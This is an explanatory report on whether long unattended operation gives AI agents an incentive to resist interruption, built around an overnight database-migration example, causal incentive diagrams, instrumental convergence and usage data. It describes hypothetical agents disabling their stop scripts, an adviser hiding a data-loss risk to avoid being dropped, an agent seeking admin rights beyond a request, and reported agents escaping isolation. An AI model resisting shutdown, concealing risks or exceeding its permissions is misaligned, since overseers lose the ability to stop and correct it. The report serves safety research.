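# Whether autonomous operation gives an AI agent an incentive to resist interruption

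## What autonomy, interruption and incentive mean

An AI agent is a software system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as editing files or running programs, and choosing each action based on the result of the last. Developers now let agents work for hours with nobody watching, and AI safety researchers disagree about whether this leads agents to resist interruption. Some argue that an agent pursuing a goal on its own over a long period will come to treat human intervention as an obstacle. Others hold that an agent can work alone for any length of time and still stop when a person tells it to.

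Suppose that at ten in the evening a company sets a coding agent to move its billing software from one database to another by seven the next morning. At 4.40, when the agent has about an hour of work left, the engineer on call orders it to stop without giving a reason. The agent could stop immediately, finish the job and then stop, or, if the company has been careless with permissions, switch off the script that would end its run. Does working alone for six hours and forty minutes give the agent any reason not to stop, and if not, what would?

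In this report, an interruption is any human act that pauses, stops, redirects or shuts down an agent while it is working. Shutdown resistance is any behaviour, whatever its cause, that prevents, delays or ignores an authorised stop. Finishing a task before stopping counts as resistance, and so would continuing to work because a bug kept the agent from reading the order to stop.

### "Without the direct intervention of humans"

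A good part of the disagreement comes from the word "autonomous". A standard definition is the one that Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, gave in a survey of research on software agents. They described a "weak notion of agency", which they thought relatively uncontentious, under which an agent is a computer system with four properties:

- Autonomy: agents "operate without the direct intervention of humans or others", and they have "some kind of control over their actions and internal state".
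- Social ability: they interact with other agents, and possibly with people, through some kind of communication language.
- Reactivity: they perceive their environment and respond in good time when it changes.
- Pro-activeness: they take the initiative in pursuit of a goal and do not merely react.

The overnight coding agent has all four, but the autonomy clause is ambiguous. An agent might *need* no intervention because it can do the work unaided, *receive* none because nobody happens to step in, or *allow* none because the agent or its design prevents anyone from stepping in.

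Autonomy can mean that an agent needs no intervention, receives none, or admits none. Only the third meaning conflicts with stopping on request. The coding agent needed no help all night, and it is just as capable after the engineer orders it to stop at 4.40. The order ends its period without intervention but changes nothing else about it. If autonomy means admitting no intervention, however, an agent that obeys the engineer was never autonomous, and resistance follows from the definition without any argument about goals.

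In most usage, an autonomous system is one that needs no intervention. Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge (1998), in *A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development*, wrote that an autonomous system "should be able to act" without direct intervention, which describes a capacity. They counted thermostats as autonomous in this sense, along with a small Unix program that displays an icon when email arrives, though they thought both too inflexible to be agents. Military usage is more explicit. The Pentagon's 2023 definition of an autonomous weapon, reproduced in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator input, and it expressly includes weapons that operators can override. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions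 Don't Need an Overhaul* explains that the Pentagon distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons by who selects the target, not by whether the operator can call the weapon off.

The "admits none" reading has a precedent in how programmers used to contrast agents with objects, the bundles of data and procedures from which much ordinary software is built. An object runs its procedures whenever another part of the program calls them. According to ADTmag's *Objects and Agents* (2001), an agent can decide when to say "Go". The course notes *Agent-Oriented Software Construction* add that "agents can say no". If an event might keep an agent from achieving its goal, the agent can decide not to act on it. A stop order at 4.40 is such an event. But these sources describe what an agent is able to do, which doesn't settle whether it would refuse the person in charge of it.

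Wooldridge and Jennings treated obedience separately from autonomy. They listed benevolence among further attributes that an agent may or may not have, and described it as the assumption that agents have no conflicting goals and so always try to do what anyone asks of them. They also listed rationality, which means roughly that an agent acts to achieve its goals and does not act in ways that would prevent their achievement, as far as its beliefs permit. If anything in their vocabulary gives an agent a reason to resist a stop order, it is rationality combined with an unfinished goal, rather than autonomy.

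### Autonomous from whom, and about what

Wooldridge and Jennings credited the clause to the Italian cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi, whose own account was more demanding. In *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, Castelfranchi (1995) argued that autonomy is relational, so a claim that a system is autonomous is incomplete unless it specifies from whom or what. He expanded on this in a commentary that Duch, Tan and Franklin (2012) published in *Cognitive Architectures and Autonomy*. He described an agent as autonomous *from* someone *as for* something, so the same agent may be autonomous in its planning but lack permission to act on its plans. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2004), in *Founding Autonomy*, extended this to resources, arguing that an agent that needs another party for a resource depends on that party.

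On this account, the coding agent is autonomous from the engineer in choosing the order in which it converts files and how it rewrites each query, but not in choosing which database to use. It depends on the company for its computer and passwords. No amount of freedom over file order would determine whether it is autonomous from the engineer in *continuing to run*.

Castelfranchi's 1995 paper also distinguished executive from motivational autonomy, and this distinction matters most here. An agent with executive autonomy can choose and carry out the means to a goal that someone else has set, without step-by-step direction. An agent with motivational autonomy has its own goals and adopts other people's only for its own reasons. Castelfranchi regarded motivational autonomy as the complete form. In the 2012 commentary, he contrasted it with "executing" orders while free to adapt only the timing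 and the means. Executing orders in this way fairly describes what most companies want from a coding agent.

In *Autonomy*, Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe drew much the same distinction. They separated autonomy as the degree to which an agent can achieve its goals without intervention from autonomy as the ability to generate goals, which they treated as something an agent either has or lacks. In their view, goals come from deeper motivations. Greed, for example, is a motivation that might generate the goal of robbing a bank.

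An agent with full motivational autonomy obeys only conditionally. *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society* (Castelfranchi, 2011) counts orders among the goals that such an agent *adopts*. The agent can violate an order, and it needs a motive to comply. That motive may be altruistic, or it may be instrumental, as with Adam Smith's butcher and baker, who feed their customers out of self-interest. The two parties may also need each other to achieve a shared goal. An agent with an instrumental motive obeys the engineer only as long as obeying serves its own interest. An altruistic agent might obey nearly always, but it would still judge for itself whether obeying would help.

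By his definition, agent *x* adopts *y*'s goal when *x* comes to have that goal because it believes *y* has it, and *x* holds the goal only "since and until" *y* does. If the coding agent in the overnight case had adopted the migration in this sense, a stop order showing that the engineer no longer wanted the migration would remove the agent's own goal of finishing it. The agent would then have no goal to protect, unless it had some further use for a finished migration.

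A goal is settled when the agent treats it as certain, so a person's wish to stop the agent gives it no information about what it should do. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that human override is a disadvantage to agents with many different goals, but limits this argument to agents whose goals are settled.

With executive autonomy alone, obedience need not be conditional. Castelfranchi listed separately the goals that someone writes into a system from outside, which the system does not adopt because it has no real choice. The company can write stopping into the task itself, for example by telling the agent to migrate the database until someone says to stop. But the company can also carelessly write the task as "finish the migration" and build an agent that treats those words as settled. Such an agent never chose its goal, but it would have no more reason to act on the engineer's change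 of mind than an agent that did.

### Goals, utility and incentives

A goal is a state of affairs that an agent selects its actions to bring about. Utility is a number that expresses how well an outcome meets the goal, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Since an agent seldom knows which outcome an action will produce, theorists weight the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. The sum is the expected utility of the action:

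EU(*a*) = Σ p(*o* given *a*) × U(*o*), summed over all outcomes *o*.

Formal work on stopping AI agents mostly concerns agents that choose the action with the highest expected utility. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) model such an agent in *Corrigibility*.

An agent's incentive to cause or prevent something is how much it gains by doing so, measured by its own goal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the coding agent's utility is 1 if the migration is complete by seven and 0 if it isn't. The chance of completion by seven is 95 per cent if the agent keeps running, and 10 per cent if it stops and the engineer has to finish by hand. Continuing has an expected utility of 0.95 and stopping has one of 0.10, so the incentive to avert the stop is 0.85, however long the agent has worked without help.

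An agent can have an incentive to resist interruption without acting on it. It may have no means of averting the stop, it may not have represented the possibility of being stopped, or its training may have given it a firm habit of stopping. Resistance can also occur without any incentive, as with the unread order. It is also not obvious that today's agents, which mostly run on language models, maximise anything. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, grants that they do only for the sake of argument. For such systems, an incentive is best understood as relative to a goal that an observer attributes to them. Experiments have to establish separately what they do when someone tries to stop them.

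An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it helps achieve another goal. For the coding agent, getting the database password is an instrumental goal, and continuing to run may be another. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would share certain instrumental goals, including staying in operation. The claim that agents will resist being stopped is based on this thesis.

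An agent's run length is easy to confuse with its planning horizon. Run length is how long the agent works between human interventions, which was six hours and forty minutes for the coding agent. Planning horizon is how far into the future the agent considers outcomes when it chooses. Either can be long while the other is short. A coding agent might work all night while choosing each edit only by whether the next test will pass. A program that allocates pension savings might run for ten seconds and weigh outcomes forty years away.

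### What different interruptions cost

Stopping an agent can mean several things, and the agent may have a strong incentive to prevent one and none to prevent another. A pause suspends work that is meant to resume. A redirection changes the agent's task. Cancellation ends the task but leaves the agent available for others, while permanent shutdown ends the agent's operation. Designers already need such distinctions. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires that a weapon unable to complete an engagement within the commander's limits either end the engagement or get operator input before continuing, and it separately requires procedures for deactivating the system's functions.

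The table shows how much expected value the coding agent loses from each interruption under two goals. The first is the goal already described, and the second also counts ten later jobs, each worth 1, which the agent has a nine-in-ten chance of completing and which nobody else would do. The redirection is an instruction to redo some files in another format, which lowers the chance of finishing by seven o'clock from 95 to 60 per cent.

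| Interruption at 4.40 | Goal: this migration only | Goal: this migration and ten later jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Half-hour pause | 0 | 0 |
| Redirection | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Cancellation | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Permanent shutdown | 0.85 | 9.85 |

The pause doesn't set back the agent's goal because the deadline leaves enough slack, but a pause until nine would be as damaging to the goal as cancellation. Permanent shutdown is no more damaging than cancellation if the goal covers only this migration. It differs from cancellation only if the agent also counts outcomes after the task, so the difference depends on the agent's goal and planning horizon. Neither column includes a loss for being switched off in itself.

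Redirection varies the most of the four kinds of interruption. A new instruction may change only how the agent pursues its goal, or it may replace the goal. An agent that judges future outcomes by its current goal will rate a replacement poorly. An agent whose goal is to do whatever the engineer currently asks loses nothing in either case.

### Corrigibility

Researchers use "corrigibility" for the disposition to tolerate or assist human correction and shutdown, and not to undermine them. Soares and colleagues gave four minimum conditions, which can be applied to the overnight case. A corrigible agent must tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, so the coding agent stops when the engineer tells it to. It must not manipulate or deceive them, so it does not invent a risk of data loss to change the engineer's mind. It should tend to repair broken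 safety measures, or at least report them, so if it notices at midnight that the stop script has failed, it tells someone. It must remain corrigible when it modifies itself, and any agents it builds must be corrigible too, so it does not start a second agent outside the engineer's reach to finish the migration.

Later definitions vary in whose correction counts. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) describe an agent that follows a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing that person. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) refers to cooperating with developers or users when they apply corrective interventions. In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) includes only changes that people request through designated channels. This limit is sensible because a corrigible coding agent has no obligation to obey a stranger who has hidden the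 word "stop" in a file it opens.

Definitions also differ over whether corrigibility concerns what the agent does or what it stands to gain. *Corrigibility in AI systems*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes corrigible agents as having *no incentives* to manipulate, resist or deceive their operators. An agent that has an incentive to avert the stop but reliably stops anyway has a corrigible disposition but fails this test. *Corrigibility*, a paper by Soares and three colleagues, most of them at MIRI, gives a reason for the stricter standard. It argues that nobody should fix a toaster design that burns the bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. A capable enough agent might find a way around whatever holds its incentive in check. This worry is stronger for agents that search hard for ways to raise their utility than for systems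 that run no such search.

Some authors use only part of the list. Thorstad sets aside deception, repair and preservation, and starts from a narrower problem that the philosopher Elliott Thornley posed in 2024: design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The competence requirement keeps the problem from being trivial, since an agent that does nothing is easy to stop. Thorstad drops the ban on causing shutdown, reasoning that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage its own shutdown. A related term, deference, means leaving a decision to a human when the agent could have acted directly, so an agent that stops only because an engineer has cut its power has not deferred.

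Soares and colleagues observed that simple agents are easy to program to shut down at the press of a button. They say trouble begins when an agent has enough autonomy and general intelligence to consider options such as disabling the shutdown code. This autonomy is executive because it concerns how many means are open to the agent. A coding agent running overnight has more of it if it can edit both the billing software and the script that would stop it than if it can edit only the billing software. The incentive to avert the stop is 0.85 in both cases.

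## Autonomy without the incentive, and the incentive without autonomy

The coding agent's incentive of 0.85 doesn't depend on whether the agent can avert the stop. Researchers who study incentives with causal diagrams use a narrower test that also depends on what the agent's choices can affect. Some systems that run unattended for years don't meet the test's condition, but a system that can do nothing without approval does meet it.

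### The causal-path test

A causal influence diagram represents a decision with arrows from causes to effects. A diagram of interruption needs three points: *D* is the agent's decision, *I* is whether the interruption takes effect, and *U* is the agent's utility. An arrow from *D* to *I* means that the agent's choice can change whether the interruption happens. An arrow from *I* to *U* means that the interruption changes how well the agent's goal is met. Other points may lie between these, such as what the engineer believes about the agent's progress.

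In *Agent Incentives* (2021), Tom Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent can have an incentive to control an interruption *I* only if a directed path runs from its decision *D* through *I* to its utility *U*. The agent's decision must be able to affect the interruption, and the interruption must be able to affect the agent's utility.

Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, gave an earlier version of the definition behind this theorem. Take the agent's best decision and some alternative, *d*. Then work out the expected utility if the interruption went as it would have gone under *d*, while everything else stayed as the best decision left it. The agent has an incentive to control the interruption if the result changes:

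E[*U*, with *I* as it would be under *d*] ≠ E[*U*]

Whichever optimal policy the agent follows, this has to hold for some *d* in some situation that can arise.

Suppose the coding agent has permission to disable the stop script. Disabling it at 4.40 is the best decision for the agent's goal, with an expected utility of 0.95. If the agent left the script alone, the stop would take effect. If the stop took effect even though the agent had disabled the script, and nothing else changed, the expected utility would fall to 0.10. Because the two values differ, the agent has an incentive to resist interruption.

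The "≠" doesn't show whether the agent gains by blocking the stop order or by letting it through. An agent that treated the order as evidence of what the engineer wants might gain by letting it through, and its diagram would have the same arrows. The test doesn't measure the size of the gain either, since gains of 0.85 and 0.0001 both satisfy it. A complete path only makes an incentive possible. Even with full control of the script, the coding agent would have had no reason to avert the half-hour pause, because it lost nothing by pausing. The test is therefore most useful for ruling incentives out. It also assumes a single decision and a correct diagram, and the second assumption is hard to meet for real software.

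### Five systems

| System | Runs without step-by-step approval | *D* affects *I* | *I* affects *U* | Incentive to control *I* possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Scheduled script that runs for years | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Long-running planner, stop signal out of reach | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| The same planner, stop signal within reach | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
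| Adviser that needs approval for every step | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The thermostat gets a "No" under "*D* affects *I*" because the diagram is meant to contain only the consequences that shape a system's choices. If a thermostat overheats a bedroom, someone may turn it off, and the room then goes cold, so its output can physically affect the temperature through an interruption. But that doesn't shape the thermostat's choices, because it follows the same rule whether nobody touches it or someone switches it off every night. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, likewise draw their diagrams to show the causal structure that a learning algorithm optimises, which may differ from the real one.

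MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, consider this kind of adaptation, in which a system would act differently if the consequences of its actions changed, the most important feature of goal-directed systems. They treat it as a matter of degree and list it separately from self-preservation. Their example is a GPS navigator, which is somewhat goal-directed but shows no drive to preserve itself.

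The scheduled script might copy a database every night for nine years without anyone looking at it. Removing it from the schedule would end the backups, which would affect any goal an observer might attribute to the script. But under the definition, the script has no incentive to resist, because an incentive requires alternatives to compare and the script has only one course of action.

These two systems have little executive autonomy because neither chooses means to a goal in any serious way, so someone who thinks autonomy breeds resistance could fairly object that they are too simple to count. That objection doesn't apply to a planner that directs the cranes at a container port for six months, revising its schedule every hour without anyone's approval. The port halts it for maintenance on dates fixed a year ahead, through a relay on a separate circuit. The planner has extensive executive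 autonomy, a long run length and plenty of unfinished work, but it cannot affect when the relay opens. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) applies the same rule: influencing a variable cannot be an instrumental goal for an agent that cannot affect it.

The planner would still do better if the maintenance never happened. Carey and colleagues discuss this difference using a chess program. An earlier definition of incentive, based on what an agent would gain from arbitrary control over a variable, implied that the program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even if it has no way to do so. The 0.85 in the overnight case is a similarly hypothetical gain. It measures what the agent has at stake, and it becomes an incentive to control the interruption only when one of the agent's actions can affect that interruption.

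If the maintenance dates are moved into a database that the planner can edit, the path is complete, even though the planner's goal, its run length and the number of people watching stay the same. The extra permission adds to the planner's executive autonomy by giving it one more means of pursuing its goal. A thousand extra permissions over crane speeds and berth assignments would add far more autonomy without creating an incentive to control the maintenance dates.

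*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a collection of small test environments for learning agents, includes a small-scale version of this case, in which the agent's whole task is a short walk to a goal. On the way, it has to cross a square that has a 50 per cent chance of halting it for the rest of the run. A button elsewhere on the grid disables the halt, but reaching it makes the walk longer. If, for illustration, the goal is worth 10 points and the detour loses 2, walking straight on scores an average of 5 and pressing the button first scores 8. The agent has an incentive to disable the halt whenever the detour loses less than half of what the goal is worth.

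Even then, whether an agent learns to disable its off switch depends on the learning method. Langlois and Everitt found that methods that search directly for the behaviour with the highest total reward can favour disabling the switch. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each possible action, instead converges on the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever overrode the agent.

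The port's fixed calendar is unusual, because people mostly stop an agent for something it has done. Whenever overseers respond to behaviour, an agent can influence their decision to stop it. It could do so harmlessly, by doing good work that nobody wants to stop, or it could hide its mistakes. Removing this influence entirely would mean stopping agents without regard to how they behave.

An AI adviser can affect whether it is interrupted only through human judgement. Suppose the engineer carries out the migration by hand while an adviser proposes each command, and the engineer reads every proposal before typing it in or rejecting it. The adviser was trained with a reward for each command a user accepted. With twenty commands to go, it detects a risk of data loss. If it mentions the risk, there is a 50 per cent chance that the engineer will stop using it. If it keeps quiet, the chance is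 10 per cent. On these invented numbers, it can expect ten more accepted commands if it mentions the risk and eighteen if it doesn't. It therefore has an incentive to avert interruption even though it has no executive autonomy.

Carey and Everitt analyse a similar system, a chatbot whose training rewards the time people spend talking to it. Their diagram has separate points for the human's request to stop and for the shutdown itself. The chatbot can influence only whether the engineer wants to shut it down, not the shutdown itself, because the engineer can close the window. *Agent Incentives* describes a comparable system that recommends posts and stands to gain clicks by shifting its users' opinions.

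Even an honest adviser would have some opportunity to avoid interruption. Carey and Everitt call a human "vigilant" if the human requests a shutdown whenever letting the agent continue has a lower expected value than stopping it. They point out that an agent can obey every request from a vigilant human and still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. The adviser might propose an order of work that leaves the database half converted for most of the night, when stopping would do more harm than continuing. A well-informed engineer would then let the work continue.

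### What autonomy adds

Executive autonomy can give an agent a way to influence whether it is interrupted, and it makes any incentive to resist interruption easier to act on. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, list autonomy as one of seven dimensions of agency, alongside goal-directedness and planning, and define it as exercising the other six without external control or intervention. They say that autonomy reduces human control and oversight, and that some tasks require this reduction. For example, a driverless car has to avoid a collision before it could consult anyone.

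An agent that takes more actions has more opportunities to affect whether it can be interrupted. Suppose each action has an independent one-in-ten-thousand chance of giving the agent a way to change the stop mechanism, perhaps by finding a password. Over *n* actions, the chance of at least one such opportunity is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ, which is 0.2 per cent for 20 actions and 39 per cent for 5,000. The agent's goal is the same in both runs, and if that goal gives it no reason to use the opportunity, the higher chance of getting one does no harm.

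People also observe longer runs less and fall further behind them. If the coding agent acts every five seconds and the engineer needs ten minutes to get to a laptop, the agent takes 120 actions before anyone can respond to an alarm. Usage figures show the same tendency. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, sampled actions taken by its customers' agents and reports some human involvement in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67 per cent on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are probably too high, because Anthropic's model Claude, which classified the actions, sometimes saw human involvement where there was none.

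People also give autonomous agents bigger jobs, so stopping one can put more unfinished work at risk. How much is at risk depends on what remains to be done and who else could do it, not directly on how long the agent has been working. If the engineer had stopped the coding agent at 10.15 in the evening, there would have been time to finish by hand. If the chance of finishing by seven would then have been 70 per cent, the agent's stake is 0.25. At 4.40 it is 0.85. At 6.30, with the migration complete, it is zero, although the agent has been running for eight and a half hours. The stake also depends on how far ahead the agent counts outcomes.

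### Having a reason and having the means

A language model produces text. The text has an effect only when some other program acts on it, and that program determines which effects are possible. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, show this with a scale of five levels, each illustrated by a line or two of code:

- At the lowest level, the program prints the model's output and does nothing else with it.
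- One level up, the output selects between branches that a developer has written.
- In a "tool call", the output picks a function and the values to run it with.
- In a multi-step agent, the output also determines whether the program goes on to another step.
- At the top level, which they call fully autonomous, the model writes new code and the program runs it.

If a model at the lowest level of autonomy wrote a working plan for disabling its stop script, the program would just print it, whereas at the highest level the same text could disable the script. The model's reasons for writing the plan, if it has any, could be the same in both cases.

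Developers can also have an agent's actions checked before they take effect. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a separate automated classifier checks each proposed action and can block it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that when a user inside the company asked for read-only access to billing data, Claude tried to set up a role with full administrative control of the account, and the classifier blocked it. Nothing suggests that Claude was trying to avoid being stopped, but an agent with that role might well have been able to prevent it.

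In Anthropic's test, the classifier blocked 89 per cent of dangerous commands. The programmer Simon Willison, who thinks auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, pointed out that the other 11 per cent would have gone through.

The surrounding program can also allow more than its developers intended. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI test in July 2026 involving about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. The agents found a way to communicate and got out onto the open internet, and about 700 of them helped compromise the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A diagram drawn from the test's specification would have had no arrows from the agents' decisions to these outcomes. Whether a planner's stop signal is "out of reach" likewise depends on the actual wiring and permissions, which someone has to verify.

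### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues, who work at Hugging Face, argue that risks to people grow as users hand over more control, and that developers should not build fully autonomous agents. They warn that steps that look safe individually can combine to cause harm. Guardrails cover only what their designers foresaw, while an agent that writes and runs its own code can keep creating processes outside them and might create one that overrides a guardrail. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America and only human cross-checking between warning systems exposed the error. They accept that autonomy brings benefits, such as more help with less effort, but they think semi-autonomous systems can provide these. They want reliable override systems and ways to verify that an agent cannot get past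 the limits people set.

Their argument holds even if the agent has no incentive to resist. A mistaken agent, or one hijacked by an attacker, does more damage when it has more means and less supervision. In terms of the path test, their top level is where developers can no longer list the routes from *D* to *I*. If nobody can verify an agent's goal, limiting its means is a sensible precaution, and the five cases are no reason to abandon it.

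Mitchell and colleagues' scale is less useful for locating the incentive. An agent at the second-highest level can work all night using only functions a developer has written, and none of those functions need affect its stop signal. The adviser gains by steering the human, yet it belongs at the lowest level, where Mitchell and colleagues describe the human as in control. Their evidence is also indirect. They gathered statements about agents from product marketing, surveys, case studies and news articles, and judged how each benefit and risk would change from one level to the next.

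Perez, a law professor, had two language models code 1,213 reported cases of AI harm, and settled some of their disagreements himself. In these cases, someone or something stopped the more autonomous systems more often. The system was stopped in 32 per cent of cases involving agentic systems, compared with 23 per cent for systems that assist a human decision and 18 per cent for non-agentic tools.

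Perez's other findings partly support Mitchell and colleagues. In 30 of the 35 cases where an agentic system could be stopped in principle but not in practice, the missing element was technical. For non-agentic systems, it was usually legal authority. He found resistance to a stop in only two of the 1,213 incidents: a Cruise robotaxi drove away from a police officer in 2022, and the chatbot Grok kept raising a political topic in 2025 despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. Neither incident establishes that the system stood to gain by resisting. The database contains only reported incidents, just 120 of them involved agentic systems, and Perez warns that autonomy was among the things his models coded least reliably.

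### How often people interrupt agents they leave alone

In Anthropic's usage data from late 2025 and early 2026, more experienced users of Claude Code let it run more freely but also interrupted it more often, which suggests that granting autonomy does not mean giving up interruption. About 20 per cent of newer users' sessions ran with every action approved automatically, compared with over 40 per cent among users with around 750 sessions behind them. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5 to about 9 per cent. A turn is one stretch of work, which ends when Claude finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

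Anthropic's explanation is plausible: experienced users stop approving each action and instead watch for problems. But the rise in interruptions is less impressive than it looks. New users who reject a proposed action have already intervened, so they have less need to interrupt. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks. If their turns run twice as long as beginners' turns, interrupting 9 per cent of them would mean slightly fewer interruptions per minute than beginners make. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

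Most turns are short, with a median of about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17 per cent of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 5 per cent because the user's requirements had changed. Many of these interruptions redirected Claude rather than shutting it down. Claude also stopped to ask questions, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. These figures come from one company's product, used mainly for programming, and they don't show whether Claude ever kept working despite an interruption.

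Approving each step is the alternative to letting an agent run, but Anthropic's later data suggest this is a weak check. Claude Code users approved 97 per cent of the permission requests they saw. In the test where the classifier blocked 89 per cent of dangerous commands, 1,053 paid testers reviewed the same commands and caught 13.6 per cent. Their catch rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after fifty or more requests. The testers were not working on their own code and may have taken less care than usual. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in longer unattended runs. Even so, an adviser that gains from approval would get past its approver more easily as the session went on.

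## Why a long-term goal can make a stop order an obstacle

An agent that can affect its own interruption still needs a reason to do so. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal supplies one. He predicted that, unless its designers took special care, a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. He described such behaviours, which nobody would have to program in, as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted" (quoted in *The Veto Variable*). Chin's *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) explains that the reasoning came from microeconomics. A disabled system makes no further progress towards almost any objective, so a system that pursues an objective rationally has a reason to stay switched on.

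The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the instrumental convergence thesis its usual wording in 2012. He paired it with the claim that intelligence and final goals are largely independent, so a very capable system could have making paperclips as its only goal. He wrote that agents that place no value on survival for its own sake would, "under a fairly wide range of conditions", still care about it "to some degree". In 2019 the computer scientist Stuart Russell summarized the point as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

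### The five premises

Applied to interruption, the argument needs five premises:

1. The agent chooses whatever it expects to achieve its goal best.
2. An interruption would lower that expected achievement.
3. The agent can change the chance of interruption, and knows that it can.
4. Resisting costs the agent less than it saves.
5. Nothing else the agent values outweighs the saving.

The agent resists if all five conditions hold. Russell's line that a robot can't fetch coffee when it's dead supports only the second. Such a robot may still have no access to its off switch, may need a lot of effort to guard it, or may put its owner's wishes ahead of fetching coffee.

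In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow distinguishes what would be useful for an agent to have from what it would be rational for the agent to pursue. He gives the example that a billion dollars would help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to pursue it because he values the time it would take more than the money. Bostrom's wording conflates the two, as if usefulness implied pursuit. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin adds that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. The premises above use a simple account, in which an act promotes a goal if it raises the goal's expected achievement.

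The overnight coding agent satisfies the first two premises by assumption, with 0.85 at stake. It satisfies the third if it has permission to edit the stop script and understands what the script does. The fourth is then easy to satisfy, since disabling the script takes one command. The agent satisfies the fifth only because it has a single goal in the example.

### How far ahead the agent counts

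Suppose that each step of work an agent completes is worth 1 to it. Before every step there is a 1 per cent chance that someone stops it for good. For a price of 5, paid at the start, it can block all interruptions. The agent completes step *k* only if nobody has stopped it before any of the first *k* steps, which has a probability of 0.99ᵏ. Over *n* steps it can expect to complete

0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99ⁿ = 99 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ)

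steps. Its expected loss to interruption is the difference between this and *n*.

| Run | Value if nobody interrupts | Expected loss to interruption | Net gain from blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 10 | 0.5 | −4.5 |
| 100 steps | 100 | 37 | 32 |
| 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 901 | 896 |
| 1,000 steps, each later step discounted by 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | −4.1 |

Blocking a stop order becomes worthwhile for the agent when the run is 33 steps long. The expected loss from being stopped at first grows faster than the length of the run, because an agent stopped early also loses every step that would have followed.

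The agent in the last row does the same thousand steps of work, but it counts the second step as worth 0.9, the third as 0.81, and so on, so steps beyond the hundredth are worth almost nothing to it. Its discount factor would have to be about 0.96 or higher before blocking was worth 5. An agent that gave every step full value but looked only ten steps ahead would also never block, however long it ran, because each time it decided, it would expect to lose only 0.5 by leaving the stop order in place, which is less than the 5 it would give up by blocking.

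As in the overnight migration, the agent's incentive to block a stop order depends on how much work remains. If an agent that doesn't discount future rewards starts with 1,000 steps to do, blocking is no longer worthwhile once 32 are left, even though the agent has by then completed 968 steps without human help.

A long planning horizon gives an agent an incentive to resist a stop order only if the later outcomes it values depend on its continuing to run. The pension program mentioned earlier weighs outcomes forty years away, but switching it off after it has printed its allocation doesn't harm those outcomes. *The Veto Variable* makes the same exception for goals that an agent can achieve by delegating the work or by starting a process that can continue without the agent.

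How much an agent must give up to block a stop order matters as much as its horizon. If that amount is 0.1, blocking is worthwhile on any run of five steps or more, and the heavily discounting agent would block too. For a coding agent with permission to edit its own stop script, the amount is much closer to 0.1 than to 5. Short horizons therefore give little protection when an agent gives up almost nothing by resisting.

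### Does the agent maximise anything?

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects to the first premise. In convergence scenarios, an optimiser has one overriding goal that determines everything else it pursues. A language model instead picks its answers partly at random from the more plausible continuations of a conversation, guided by the whole conversation so far. On this view, the instruction to migrate the database and the engineer's order to stop both influence what the coding agent does next, and the instruction to migrate won't necessarily dominate.

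One reply is that people don't deploy the language model alone. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, grants that language models aren't particularly agentic by themselves. But developers embed them in larger systems that take an objective from a user, plan how to achieve it, carry out the plan and revise it in light of the results. Aaron Clark's *The Veto Variable* makes a weaker assumption, requiring only that the agent behave approximately as if it were maximising some objective, whatever goes on inside it.

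These replies show only that the premise could be true of an agent built on a language model. The approximation might also be good while the agent is fixing failed tests but poor once a person tells it to stop.

### What "most reward functions" means

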